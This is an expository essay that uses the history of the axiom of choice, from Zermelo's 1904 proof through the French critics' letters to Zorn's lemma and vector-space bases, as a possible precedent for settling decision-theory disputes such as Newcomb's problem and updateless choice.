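# The axiom of choice controversy as a precedent for settling disputes in decision theory

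## The axiom of choice, Newcomb's problem and updateless choice

The axiom of choice is a principle of set theory, the branch of mathematics that studies collections of objects, called sets. It states that for any collection of nonempty sets there is a function that picks one member from each. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo first stated it explicitly in 1904, in a proof that many of his colleagues attacked, but it is now one of the standard axioms of mathematics. A common account is that mathematicians accepted the axiom because it was fruitful, meaning that it led to new results, simpler proofs and unified theories, and that self-evidence played little part.

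Decision theorists, who study what a rational agent should choose given its beliefs and aims, have disagreed about Newcomb's problem since 1969. In this problem, an agent must take one box or two after a reliable predictor has forecast the choice and filled the boxes accordingly. A related dispute concerns updateless principles, under which an agent keeps to the plan that was best before it received some piece of evidence, even after receiving it. People who defend one-boxing or updateless principles often argue that agents who choose in these ways tend to end up richer in the disputed cases. This looks like the argument from fruitfulness for the axiom of choice, so the history of the axiom is a possible precedent. However, the philosophy of set theory and decision theory have separate literatures, and no published work appears to argue for the comparison in full.

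### The axiom of choice

An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof and use to prove other statements. The standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice are called ZF, after Zermelo and Abraham Fraenkel. Most of them are modest claims about which sets exist, for example that any two objects together form a set. ZFC adds the axiom of choice to ZF. *A Gentle Introduction to the Axiom of Choice* (Blass and Kulshreshtha, 2025) describes ZFC as the standard axiomatic basis for mathematics.

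Kurt Gödel showed in the 1930s that the other standard axioms of set theory, known as ZF, cannot refute the axiom of choice, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it either. Both results assume that ZF is free of contradiction. The axiom of choice is therefore independent of ZF, and anyone deciding whether to accept it needs other grounds.

The axiom of choice concerns choice functions, which assign to each set in a collection one of that set's members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice* gives the example of the nonempty subsets of {0, 1}, which are {0}, {1} and {0, 1}. A choice function must send {0} to 0 and {1} to 1, but it can send {0, 1} to either 0 or 1, so this collection has exactly two choice functions. ZF is enough to prove that a choice function exists for any finite collection of nonempty sets. It is not always enough for infinite collections,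 even if every set in the collection is tiny.

Choosing from infinitely many sets does not always require the axiom. For the collection of all pairs of real numbers, the rule "take the smaller number" picks a member from every pair. It is far from obvious how to produce a choice function for the collection of all pairs of arbitrary *sets* of real numbers, because such sets have no standard counterpart to "smaller".

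Bertrand Russell (1919), in *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy*, illustrated when the axiom of choice is needed with a millionaire who bought a pair of socks whenever he bought a pair of boots, until he had infinitely many pairs of each. One can count the boots by going through the pairs in order and putting the left boot of each before the right. The socks in a pair have no left and right, so putting them all in sequence would take infinitely many arbitrary decisions, one for each pair. Without the axiom of choice, nothing guarantees that a set containing one sock from each pair exists. Russell conceded that real socks differ in their position in space, which would supply a rule, and he asked the reader for a little goodwill. The example only has to show how a rule might be lacking.

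Blass and Kulshreshtha conclude that the axiom is not needed wherever there is a rule for choosing that can be written in the formal language of set theory. Some arguments that seem to need the axiom therefore do not. The usual proof that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence involves picking infinitely many terms, one after another, with several candidates at each step. But the terms come in a fixed order, so "take the earliest suitable term" is a rule. The axiom matters only where no such rule is available, and there it asserts that a choice function exists without giving a method for constructing it. Early critics objected above all to this lack of a method.

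Zermelo used the axiom to prove that every set, including the real numbers, has a well-ordering, meaning an ordering in which every nonempty subset has a first member. The natural numbers are well-ordered in their usual order, but the positive real numbers are not, because there is no smallest one. The axiom also follows from the claim that every set has a well-ordering, so the two are equivalent.

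### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). In the version used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), a predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice. Before leaving, she put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and nothing if she expected two-boxing.

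| | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019), a lecture handout, first poses the choice without a predictor. In that version there is no reason to leave $1,000 behind. Adding a predictor makes the agent's choice evidence of what the boxes contain, but gives the agent no power over the contents, which are already in place. The dispute is about whether that evidence should count when making the choice.

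If it should, the agent calculates the expected value of each act using probabilities conditional on that act. The opaque box is 99% likely to be full if the agent one-boxes and 99% likely to be empty if it two-boxes.

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing wins by a wide margin on this calculation. With these sums of money, and if the predictor is equally accurate for both kinds of agent, one-boxing still comes out ahead as long as her accuracy is above 50.05%.

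Suppose instead that the agent holds the contents fixed. Let *p* be the probability that the opaque box is full. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so *p* is the same whichever act the agent considers.

- One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. The agent can see this without using probabilities, because the bottom figure in each column of the table is $1,000 larger than the top one. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing.

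Dominance reasoning can mislead when outcomes depend on acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. The reasoning fails because studying raises his chance of passing. Both sides of the debate over Newcomb's problem accept that an agent must account for how outcomes depend on acts, but they disagree about which kind of dependence matters.

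Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good an outcome the agent should expect, given that it does the act. It uses ordinary conditional probabilities, P(state | act), which give the $990,000 and $11,000 of the first calculation and so lead to one-boxing. Causal decision theory ranks acts by the outcomes that the agent can expect them to cause. Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 formulation, which follows a suggestion of Robert Stalnaker's, uses the probability of the conditional "if the agent *were* to do this act, that state *would* obtain". Taking a box now has no effect on an earlier prediction, so this probability is the same for both acts, which leads to the second calculation and to two-boxing.

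Causal decision theory is appealing partly because in some cases it looks foolish to choose an act for what it indicates rather than what it causes. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss one such case, the smoking lesion, which they take from Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. On the standard form of evidential decision theory, an agent who would enjoy smoking refrains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. This seems a mistake to most people, because the agent either has the lesion or does not, and it gives up a pleasure for nothing. Causal decision theorists think that one-boxers make the same mistake when they give up $1,000.

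Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. Nozick found that nearly everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, but they split almost evenly over what it was. Wikipedia's *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0% favoured two boxes, 31.2% favoured one, and the rest chose neither answer.

Newcomb's problem can arise without a mysterious predictor. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that two people who reason in the same way face a problem of the same form when each must decide in isolation whether to cooperate with the other. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These payoffs are the same as those in the table above, with the other person's decision in place of the prediction.

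### Updateless principles and Parfit's hitchhiker

Evidential and causal decision theorists both assess an act given everything the agent knows when it acts. Under an updateless principle, the agent should instead follow the policy that was best before the evidence came in. A policy is a rule that fixes in advance what the agent does in each situation it might face. The name "updateless" refers to updating, the ordinary practice of revising one's probabilities as evidence arrives.

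Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows what difference this makes. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the traveller agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She cannot enforce the agreement, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether the traveller means it, and she leaves behind anyone she thinks is lying. Death would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, should the traveller pay?

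A causal decision theorist says no, because the rescue is over and paying can only cost $1,000. An evidential decision theorist agrees, because she already knows that she is safe, so paying would give her no further evidence of a rescue and would leave her $1,000 poorer. But a traveller who can foresee this reasoning cannot sincerely promise to pay, and the driver will probably notice.

The comparison gives a different result when made in the desert. Suppose the driver is 99% accurate in judging both honest and false promises. A traveller whose policy is to pay then has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of dying, for an expected loss of $10,990. A traveller who promises but will not pay has a 99% chance of dying, for an expected loss of $990,000. Paying is much the better policy, and an agent who follows an updateless principle still pays in the city, knowing that the money now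 buys nothing.

The same reasoning leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, since one-boxing was the policy with the better prospects before the predictor made the prediction. Even a causal decision theorist would bind herself to one-box at that point if she could, because her commitment would help to cause the prediction. She can also agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and still hold that the act itself is irrational. She disagrees with the updateless view about whether the merits of a policy can make an act rational when the agent knows that the act will do no good. An argument for one-boxing is not necessarily an argument for updateless choice, because the evidential decision theorist one-boxes but refuses to pay the driver.

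In a 2017 paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out functional decision theory, which holds that an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Agents who follow the theory one-box and pay the driver. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, agents choose whole policies, much as updateless principles require.

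### Two ways to justify a principle

Philosophers of mathematics distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic justification for an axiom. Intrinsic justification comes from the axiom's obviousness or from the concept it describes, as when someone holds that a choice function must exist because of what a set is. Extrinsic justification comes from the axiom's consequences, and Gödel and later the philosopher Penelope Maddy gave influential accounts of it. Blass and Kulshreshtha offer extrinsic support for the axiom of choice when they argue that much of mathematics needs it and that it shortens proofs of some results already provable in ZF.

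Obviousness has not been a reliable guide to the axiom of choice. According to Russell, Zermelo regarded the axiom as an unquestionable truth. To Russell himself it seemed plainly true at first, but he became more doubtful the longer he reflected. The mathematician Jerry Bona joked in 1977 that the axiom is obviously true and that the well-ordering principle, which is logically equivalent to it, is obviously false.

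Intuitions also conflict over principles of choice. Many people feel that the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this case with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the agent sees that both are full. The common view is that the agent should take both, yet they argue that the two cases have the same structure, because in each someone confers $1,000,000 on exactly those agents she predicts will later give up $1,000. They allow that the hitchhiker's debt to a rescuer may affect the first judgement, so the match is looser than a proved equivalence in set theory. It is still close enough to make intuition a poor way to decide between the theories. They instead compare how much money each theory's followers get, arguing that the better theory of rational choice is the one whose followers get more of what they want.

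That argument is extrinsic in form, and it has critics even among those who take success seriously. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, holds that the money evidential decision theorists make in Newcomb's problem does not vindicate their theory, because their success does not carry over to other problems. The two cases also differ in what counts as a result, since an axiom yields theorems and a principle of choice yields payoffs to the agents who follow it. Could decision theorists still come to accept a disputed principle of choice for its results, as mathematicians are usually said to have accepted the axiom of choice?

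## The attack on Zermelo's proof and his defence, 1904 to 1908

Zermelo introduced the axiom of choice to prove that every set has a well-ordering. Georg Cantor, the German founder of set theory, had claimed this without proof in 1883, calling it a law of thought. By 1904 few mathematicians were willing to accept it on that basis.

### Why Cantor's claim needed a proof

Cantor based his theory of number on counting. Counting a set puts its elements in a well-ordering, which has a first element and, after any elements already counted, a next one if any are left. Every well-ordering of a finite set gives the same result, but for an infinite set the result can depend on the order. One can count the natural numbers as 0, 1, 2 and so on, or count all the even numbers first and then all the odd ones, so that 1 comes after infinitely many others. Cantor therefore distinguished ordinal numbers, which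 describe well-orderings, from cardinal numbers, which describe size. He then used the ordinals to construct a scale of infinite sizes, called the alephs. The smallest is ℵ₀, the size of the set of natural numbers, and the next is ℵ₁.

A set has a place on this scale only if it has a well-ordering, and nobody had found one for the real numbers. If they had none, Cantor's conjecture that their size is ℵ₁ would be false, and there would be no guarantee that, of any two infinite sets, one is at least as large as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zermelo's Axiomatization of Set Theory* (2013) reports that not long after 1883 Cantor came to doubt whether the real numbers have a well-ordering, and that he later looked for arguments.

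Cantor's arguments relied on picking elements out of a set one after another until none remained. When Zermelo edited Cantor's papers in 1932, he objected that Cantor was applying an intuition of time to a process that goes beyond all intuition. Successive picks need a well-ordered series of moments, and for a large enough set that series would have to be longer than anyone had reason to think possible.

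Other mathematicians also treated the question as open. David Hilbert, the leading mathematician at Göttingen, included the well-ordering of the real numbers in the first problem on his 1900 list, and Russell wrote in 1903 that Cantor's assumption seemed unwarranted. In 1904 the Hungarian mathematician Julius König told an international congress in Heidelberg that he had proved that the real numbers have no well-ordering. His proof contained an error, which Zermelo found within a day, according to one account repeated in the blog essay *Set Theory Jottings 5. Zermelo to the Rescue! (Part 1)*. On 24 September, Zermelo sent Hilbert a letter with a proof that every set has a well-ordering (Hallett 2010, *Zermelo 1904*). The published version is just under three pages long.

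### The proof

Let M be any set. The proof has four steps.

1. Fix a choice function γ on the nonempty subsets of M, as the axiom of choice allows, and write γ(X) for the element it picks from X.
2. Consider the well-ordered subsets that γ generates, which Zermelo called γ-sets. In a γ-set, each element is the one that γ picks from whatever is left of M after removing all the earlier elements. The first element is therefore always m₁ = γ(M), and the second, if there is one, is m₂ = γ(M − {m₁}). Both {m₁} and {m₁, m₂}, in that order, are γ-sets.
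3. Show that any two γ-sets agree as far as both go. If they disagreed, there would be a first position at which they had different elements. But the elements before that position would be the same in both, so γ would be picking from the same remainder, and it would pick the same element. Hence one of the two γ-sets is an initial part of the other, or they are identical.
4. Combine all the γ-sets into a single set L. Because they agree with one another, their orderings fit together into one well-ordering, and L is itself a γ-set, the largest there is. Suppose L left out some of M. Then γ would pick an element from the part left out, and adding this element to the end of L would make a larger γ-set, which is a contradiction. So L is the whole of M, and M has a well-ordering.

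For example, let M be the natural numbers, and let γ pick the smallest even number in a set, or the smallest odd number if the set has no even ones. The first γ-sets are {0}, {0, 2} and {0, 2, 4}. The set of all even numbers is also a γ-set, and adding 1 after them gives another, because γ picks 1 from the odd numbers that remain. The union of all the γ-sets gives M the order 0, 2, 4, …, 1, 3, 5, ….

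This example does not need the axiom, since a rule supplies γ. Nobody had such a rule for the subsets of the real numbers. In that case, the proof shows only that a well-ordering exists if a choice function does, and gives no way to write the ordering down.

Cantor picked elements one at a time, with each pick depending on those before it. Zermelo's main change was to start with a choice function, which settles at once what to pick from every subset of M, including subsets that never come up in the construction. He thus replaced an endless process with a single assumption about what exists, and much of the controversy was about that assumption.

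### The five letters

The American mathematician Wilson (1908), in *Logic and the Continuum*, wrote that Zermelo's solution "has not been generally regarded with favor". But the critics had different reasons, and some of them did not object to the axiom.

In a short reply published in 1905, the French analyst Émile Borel argued that Zermelo had only shown the problem of well-ordering a set to be equivalent to the problem of picking an element from each of its subsets. Borel thought that solving the second problem required a way to determine those elements, at least in theory. He held that uncountably many arbitrary choices (more than there are natural numbers) were outside mathematics.

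Jacques Hadamard wrote to his colleague Borel in Zermelo's defence, and René Baire and Henri Lebesgue joined the correspondence on Borel's side. The letters appeared together in Hadamard's *Cinq lettres sur la théorie des ensembles* (1905). Lebesgue reduced the dispute to whether one can prove that a mathematical object exists without defining it, that is, without naming a property that it alone has. He allowed that the answer was a matter of convention, but he thought that mathematicians could build securely only if they answered no. He also asked how Zermelo could be sure that he was always thinking of the same choice function, since the proof refers to one function throughout but never singles it out from the many possible ones.

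Baire went further and denied that being given an infinite set means being given its subsets. He thought it misleading to imagine such a set as a bag of marbles that one person hands to another. Choosing an element from every subset therefore had no meaning for him. He agreed that Zermelo's assumption was not contradictory, but thought Zermelo had shown only that mathematicians see no contradiction in imagining every set as well-ordered.

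Hadamard conceded that Zermelo gave no method for carrying out the choices, and that perhaps nobody ever would, but he thought this left open whether a choice function exists. He assigned the question of whether anyone can describe the function to psychology, because it concerns human minds. He added that Zermelo's choices, unlike Cantor's, do not depend on one another, so they need no order. It should then not matter whether there are countably or uncountably many choices, although Borel had objected only to the uncountable case. Lebesgue agreed that it did not matter, but concluded that countably many choices without a rule were just as doubtful.

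Hadamard also argued from history. Some of Bernhard Riemann's opponents in the nineteenth century had insisted that every function must have a formula, and Hadamard saw Lebesgue's demand for a defining law as the same mistake. He believed that mathematics had made its essential progress by admitting notions that earlier mathematicians had excluded because they could not describe them. Lebesgue's demand would also eliminate Cantor's larger infinities, because there are only countably many finite strings of words and so only countably many functions that someone can define in finitely many words.

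Hadamard said the two sides had different conceptions of mathematics and predicted that neither would ever change its position. His description seems fair, because they agreed about what Zermelo had deduced but disagreed about what "exists" meant in his conclusion. Lebesgue associated his view with Leopold Kronecker, whom many now see as a forerunner of constructive mathematics.

### Peano, Poincaré and Russell

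The Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano had already rejected infinitely many arbitrary choices in 1890, in a paper on differential equations. In 1906 he gave a reason based on the *Formulario*, his system for writing out mathematics in symbols. As Cramer (2017) reconstructs the argument in *Modelling argumentation on Axiom of Choice in ASPIC-END*, a proof that makes *n* arbitrary choices needs *n* + 2 propositions in Peano's notation. A proof that made infinitely many choices would therefore need infinitely many propositions, and no proof is infinitely long. Since Peano could not derive Zermelo's principle from the principles he already accepted, he rejected it.

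Peano was right that repeating the finite case never reaches the infinite one, and Cohen later confirmed that the axiom does not follow from ZF. But this does not rule out adding the axiom as a new principle. With the axiom, a mathematician can state in one line that a choice function exists and then use it, without listing the choices one by one.

The German mathematicians Felix Bernstein and Arthur Schoenflies thought that the last step of the proof might lead to a paradox. Cesare Burali-Forti had shown in 1897 that the collection of all ordinal numbers leads to a contradiction, because its own ordering would correspond to an ordinal larger than any in the collection. Adding one more element to the end of L seemed similar. Zermelo answered that his principles excluded a set of all ordinals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his attitude unfair, since in 1904 he had not yet stated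 which principles for forming sets he relied on.

Henri Poincaré also objected to the last step, but because it contains a circular definition. Zermelo defined L as the union of all the γ-sets, and L is itself a γ-set, so the definition refers to a collection that includes L. Poincaré blamed definitions of this kind for the paradoxes of set theory. He rejected Zermelo's proof but not the axiom of choice. In *Mathématiques et intuitions*, Longy (2001) examines his attempt to give the axiom a foundation in intuition, and she thinks it proves less than he believed.

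Russell had arrived at an equivalent of the axiom independently while studying multiplication. If one multiplies infinitely many numbers and none of them is zero, the product should not be zero either, but this holds only if one can select a member from each of the corresponding sets. He looked for a proof without success, then wrote to the English mathematician G. H. Hardy that he could not rule the assumption out but had no grounds for accepting it. Hardy did not find it exactly obvious either, but the contrary seemed more paradoxical to him the more he thought about it, and he was inclined to assume the axiom unless it led to contradictions. Russell doubted that anyone could know that an undefined choice function existed, but unlike Lebesgue he did not claim that such a function could not exist.

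### Zermelo's reply

In 1908 Zermelo published a second proof of the same theorem, followed by seventeen pages of answers to his critics. He also restated the axiom without mentioning choice. In the new version, if a set divides into nonempty parts that do not overlap, it has a subset that shares exactly one element with each part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a plane divided into horizontal lines, where the vertical axis meets each line at exactly one point. The new wording made it harder to object that no one could carry out infinitely many acts of choice. It did not address Lebesgue's objection, because Zermelo was still asserting that a set exists without defining it.

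Zermelo admitted that he could not prove the axiom, but pointed out that every proof starts from something unproved, so a lack of proof was not a reason to reject it. To refute it, his critics would have to find a case in which it fails or derive a contradiction from it, and none of them had tried. He compared his position to that of geometers, who keep using the parallel axiom even though nobody can derive it from the other axioms.

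Zermelo then asked how Peano had arrived at the principles of the *Formulario*, which Peano could not prove either. He answered that Peano must have examined the inferences that mathematicians had come to accept as valid, and then pointed out that the principles behind them were self-evident and necessary for science. One could argue for the axiom of choice in the same way. In *Believing the Axioms. I*, Maddy (1988) identifies the appeal to self-evidence as intrinsic justification and the appeal to necessity as extrinsic. The first detailed defence of the axiom thus used both, and anyone who says that the axiom won acceptance by fruitfulness alone must explain why the intrinsic part did not matter.

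### What tacit use proves

Zermelo defended the axiom as self-evident by pointing out that mathematicians had used it for years without stating it. He named Cantor, König and Richard Dedekind, as well as Bernstein and Schoenflies, who had attacked his proof. He argued that only self-evidence could explain such extensive use.

Cantor, for example, argued in his 1895 proof that every infinite set has a countably infinite subset because after removing finitely many elements one can always remove another. Each removal is unproblematic, but the whole sequence requires infinitely many choices, and in general there is no rule for making them. Russell later found a similar gap in his own 1901 proof about two collections of non-overlapping sets. He had paired each set in the first collection with a set of the same size in the second, and concluded that the two collections had equally many elements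 in total. But to combine the pairs, he had to choose one of the many ways to match the elements of each set with those of its partner.

Maddy reports that Baire, Borel and Lebesgue also used the axiom unconsciously. Lebesgue's theory of measure, which extends the idea of length to complicated sets of real numbers, shows how easily this could happen. A set has measure zero if one can cover it with a sequence of intervals whose total length is as small as one likes. The theory requires that the union of countably many sets of measure zero also has measure zero. In the usual proof, one fixes any ε > 0 and covers the first set with intervals of total length less than ε/2, the second with intervals totalling less than ε/4, and so on, which keeps the overall length below ε. Each set has many suitable coverings and there is no general rule for selecting one, so the proof makes infinitely many arbitrary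 choices.

The five letters also contain cases that are less clearly uses of the axiom. One concerns power series that define functions that cannot be extended beyond the series' circle of convergence. Mathematicians had once thought that these series were exceptional, and Borel had argued against this. Hadamard replied that Borel's argument relied on correspondences that he could not describe, and that the older opinion would be correct if one considered only series with a describable law. Borel answered that he constantly used arguments of this type, though with many scruples. He compared them to theories in mathematical physics, which can guide a researcher to new results without claiming to express reality. Lebesgue gave an example from his own thesis, where he had proved that certain measurable sets exist while doubting that anyone could ever name one. He added that he would not have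 felt entitled to begin a further argument by supposing he had chosen such a set.

These examples show that Borel and Lebesgue did not always insist on definable objects. This does not by itself mean that they used the axiom of choice without realising it, since one can prove that an undescribed object exists without making infinitely many choices. The examples also show that both men knew they were relying on such objects and had tried to limit how much depended on them.

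A critic who really has used the axiom cannot reject it without finding new proofs or giving up some of his results. This is a serious difficulty, but it does not compel him to accept the axiom. Lebesgue was willing to give up at least some results. In his letter he declined to regard Cantor's theorem about countable subsets as proved, although he strongly doubted that anyone would ever name an exception. Russell found the gap in his own proof and remained sceptical of the axiom.

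Tacit use does not show that a principle is self-evident either. Mathematicians who used the axiom without noticing had never considered whether it was true, and may have assumed that what works for finitely many choices works for infinitely many. According to Cramer, Peano was the first mathematician to explicitly discuss infinitely many arbitrary choices, and he ruled them out. Peano's rejection also contradicts Zermelo's 1904 statement that mathematicians applied the principle everywhere without hesitation.

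The case of the German logician Gottlob Frege is an even clearer warning against arguing from use. Frege assumed that for every concept there is a collection of exactly the things that fall under it, and he believed that mathematicians widely relied on this assumption, at least implicitly. In 1902 Russell told him that it led to a contradiction. If Frege was right about how common the assumption was, then mathematicians can use a principle widely and successfully even though it is inconsistent. Zermelo knew about the paradox and designed his 1908 axioms to avoid it, but he did not apply its lesson to his own argument from use.

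### Necessity for science

Zermelo conceded that self-evidence was to some degree subjective, but he thought that whether science needs the axiom could be settled objectively. He listed seven theorems and problems that he believed no one could deal with without it. One was that the union of countably many countable sets is countable. Another was that a set is finite if it is not the same size as any of its proper subsets. A third, the partition principle, was that a set cannot be divided into more parts than it has elements. *Set Theory Jottings 5. Zermelo to the Rescue! (Part 1)* notes that later logicians have generally confirmed that these results need some form of choice. For example, ZF alone does not prove the partition principle, though it was still unknown when Cramer wrote whether the principle requires the full axiom.

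This is a better argument than the one from tacit use, because it rests on definite claims that mathematicians could check. Zermelo also chose examples of a kind that most mathematicians had accepted before the controversy began, so he did not have to persuade them that such results were worth having. However, the argument has little force against someone willing to do without them. Zermelo insisted that "principles must be judged from the point of view of science", and he described mathematics without the axiom as artificially mutilated. Lebesgue could reply that results obtained from undefined objects were not yet part of the science.

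Cramer's formal model of the debate helps separate the objections that Zermelo answered from those he did not. The model represents the arguments of Zermelo, Peano, Lebesgue and Hadamard as chains of rules, some of which can defeat others. Zermelo's 1904 argument fails in the model because Peano had already questioned the axiom in print. His 1908 argument survives and defeats Peano's assumption that every acceptable proof must fit into the *Formulario*. Lebesgue's and Hadamard's arguments contradict each other, and neither prevails.

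In the model, an argument that none of the four put forward finally defeats Lebesgue. It starts from Zermelo's case for accepting the axiom, and its conclusion is that one can prove that an object exists without defining it. The argument succeeds only because Cramer ranks Zermelo's premises above Lebesgue's, and he acknowledges that a different ranking could have reversed the result. One highly ranked premise is that wide use makes a principle intuitively evident, which is hard to maintain after Frege. Without that premise, the case against Lebesgue in 1908 rested mainly on seven results that needed the axiom, and on how many more would turn out to need it.

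## How the axiom came to be accepted after 1908

In 1908 Zermelo could list only seven theorems and problems that he thought needed the axiom of choice. Over the next thirty years mathematicians found many more, some of the most influential in abstract algebra, then a young subject. Opposition continued for much of this period. Blass and Kulshreshtha quote Hilbert, who in 1926 still described the axiom as the one "most attacked up to the present in the mathematical literature".

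### Steinitz's theory of fields

A field is a system of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). The rational, real and complex numbers are fields, and some fields are finite. In 1910 the German mathematician Ernst Steinitz published the first systematic study of fields in general. *In Memoriam Ernst Steinitz (1871-1928)* (Roquette, 2010) says the study's most important result is probably that every field has an algebraic closure.

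The equation x² = −1 has no solution in the real numbers, but every polynomial equation has a solution in the complex numbers. The complex numbers are the smallest enlargement of the real numbers with this property, called their algebraic closure. Steinitz showed that any field can be enlarged in the same way. He went through the polynomials one after another, adding a root wherever one was missing. For the rational numbers this needs no new axiom, because there is a rule for listing the polynomials in a sequence. An arbitrary field may have no such rule, so Steinitz relied on Zermelo's theorem that every set has a well-ordering.

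Steinitz knew that many mathematicians rejected the axiom behind this theorem. He wrote that the axiom seemed unavoidable in his proof, and predicted that resistance would fade as people realised that some questions could not be decided without it. He was partly right about the proof, since ZF alone does not prove that every field has an algebraic closure, but Roquette notes that Bernhard Banaschewski derived the result in 1992 from a principle weaker than the full axiom.

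Other algebraists soon built on Steinitz's work. They wanted to use his theory, and the axiom came as part of it. Emmy Noether, who did much to create modern algebra, cited his paper in everything she published over the following decade except her work on mathematical physics, and she urged her students to read it. In 1927, Emil Artin and Otto Schreier used the well-ordering theorem in a similar construction for ordered fields. Helmut Hasse included Steinitz's theory in a textbook the same year. He and Reinhold Baer later had the original paper reprinted as a book, with comments that simplified its well-ordering arguments. In 1929, Saunders Mac Lane, then a student at Yale, was reading Steinitz on his teacher's advice.

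### Sierpiński's survey

In 1918 the Polish mathematician Wacław Sierpiński published a long survey of the axiom's role in set theory and mathematical analysis. He examined which known theorems relied on the axiom and where it entered their proofs, and he thought this was worth knowing whether or not one accepted the axiom. Zermelo had similarly proposed in 1908 to separate the theorems that need the axiom from those that do not.

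Mathematicians could work with the axiom before they agreed about it, because someone who doubted it could still accept a proof that it implied a certain theorem. Those who used the axiom in print therefore did not always believe it.

Alfred Tarski, who worked in Warsaw like Sierpiński, proved in 1924 that the axiom is equivalent to the statement that every infinite set X has as many elements as there are ordered pairs of elements of X. Schechter, in *a home page for the AXIOM OF CHOICE*, repeats Tarski's story of trying to publish this result in Paris. In the story, Maurice Fréchet rejected the paper because an implication between two well-known truths was not new, and Lebesgue rejected it because an implication between two false statements was of no interest. The story was printed second-hand many years later, but Lebesgue's part in it agrees with his letters of 1905.

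### Zorn's lemma

Proofs that used well-orderings were often long, and they brought Cantor's infinite ordinals into algebra. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, algebraists around Noether came to regard these methods as "transcendental" devices. Mathematicians replaced them with *maximal principles*, which state that certain collections have a member that cannot be enlarged. Felix Hausdorff stated the first one explicitly in 1909 and derived it from the axiom of choice. Kazimierz Kuratowski used several in 1922 to avoid ordinals. Max Zorn, who apparently did not know of the earlier versions, formulated his own in Hamburg in 1933 and published it in 1935.

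One version of Zorn's lemma concerns *chains*, which are collections of sets in which, of any two sets, one contains the other. Suppose that, in a nonempty collection of sets, the union of every nonempty chain of members is also a member. Zorn's lemma states that the collection then has a maximal member, meaning one that no other member contains.

This is plausible because we can start with any member of the collection and keep picking larger ones until we reach a maximal one. After infinitely many picks, we take the union of everything so far and continue. The process must eventually stop, because otherwise it would run through more members than the collection has. The axiom of choice lets us make all these picks, and the argument resembles Zermelo's 1904 proof.

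The axiom also follows from Zorn's lemma. Given a collection of nonempty sets, a partial choice function picks a member from each of some or all of the sets. The lemma gives a maximal partial choice function, which is one that cannot be extended. If it missed a set, picking a member of that set would extend it, so it must cover the whole collection.

Artin seems to have been the first to notice that Zorn's lemma implies the axiom of choice. Zorn thought of his principle more as an axiom than as a theorem, and hoped that algebraists would use it instead of well-orderings. Many did, and most algebraists now meet the axiom of choice as Zorn's lemma.

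### A basis for every vector space

A vector space is a collection of objects, called vectors, that one can add and multiply by the numbers in some field. The points of the plane form a vector space over the real numbers, and so do the infinite sequences of real numbers. A basis is a set of vectors from which one can build every vector in exactly one way, by adding multiples of finitely many of them. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a basis of the plane.

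A basis for the infinite sequences is much harder to find. The obvious candidates are (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, but adding multiples of finitely many of these only gives sequences with finitely many nonzero terms, so it never gives (1, 1, 1, …). One can put this sequence into the set, and then another that is still missing, but nobody has a rule that completes the process. Georg Hamel had the same difficulty in 1905 with the real numbers, treated as a vector space over the rational numbers. He obtained a basis from the well-ordering theorem, which Zermelo had proved the year before.

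Zorn's lemma gives a short proof that every vector space has a basis. A set of vectors is *independent* if no vector in it is a sum of multiples of finitely many others in the set.

1. Consider the collection of all independent subsets of V. It is not empty, because the empty set is independent.
2. Take any nonempty chain of independent subsets, and let U be its union. Suppose U were not independent. Then some vector in U would be a sum of multiples of finitely many others in U. Each of these vectors comes from some set in the chain, and since there are finitely many of them, one set in the chain contains them all. That set would not be independent, which is a contradiction. So U is independent and belongs to the collection.
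3. By Zorn's lemma, the collection has a maximal member B.
4. Suppose B did not produce some vector v. Then B together with v would still be independent. To see this, suppose that cv + c₁b₁ + … + cₙbₙ = 0, where the bs are distinct vectors in B. If c were not zero, one could divide by it and express v in terms of B. So c is zero, and then the other coefficients are zero too, because B is independent. But this makes B together with v a larger independent set, which contradicts step 3. So B produces every vector, and it does so in only one way because it is independent.

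Only step 3 uses the axiom. The proof shows that B exists but doesn't describe any of its members, which is what Lebesgue objected to.

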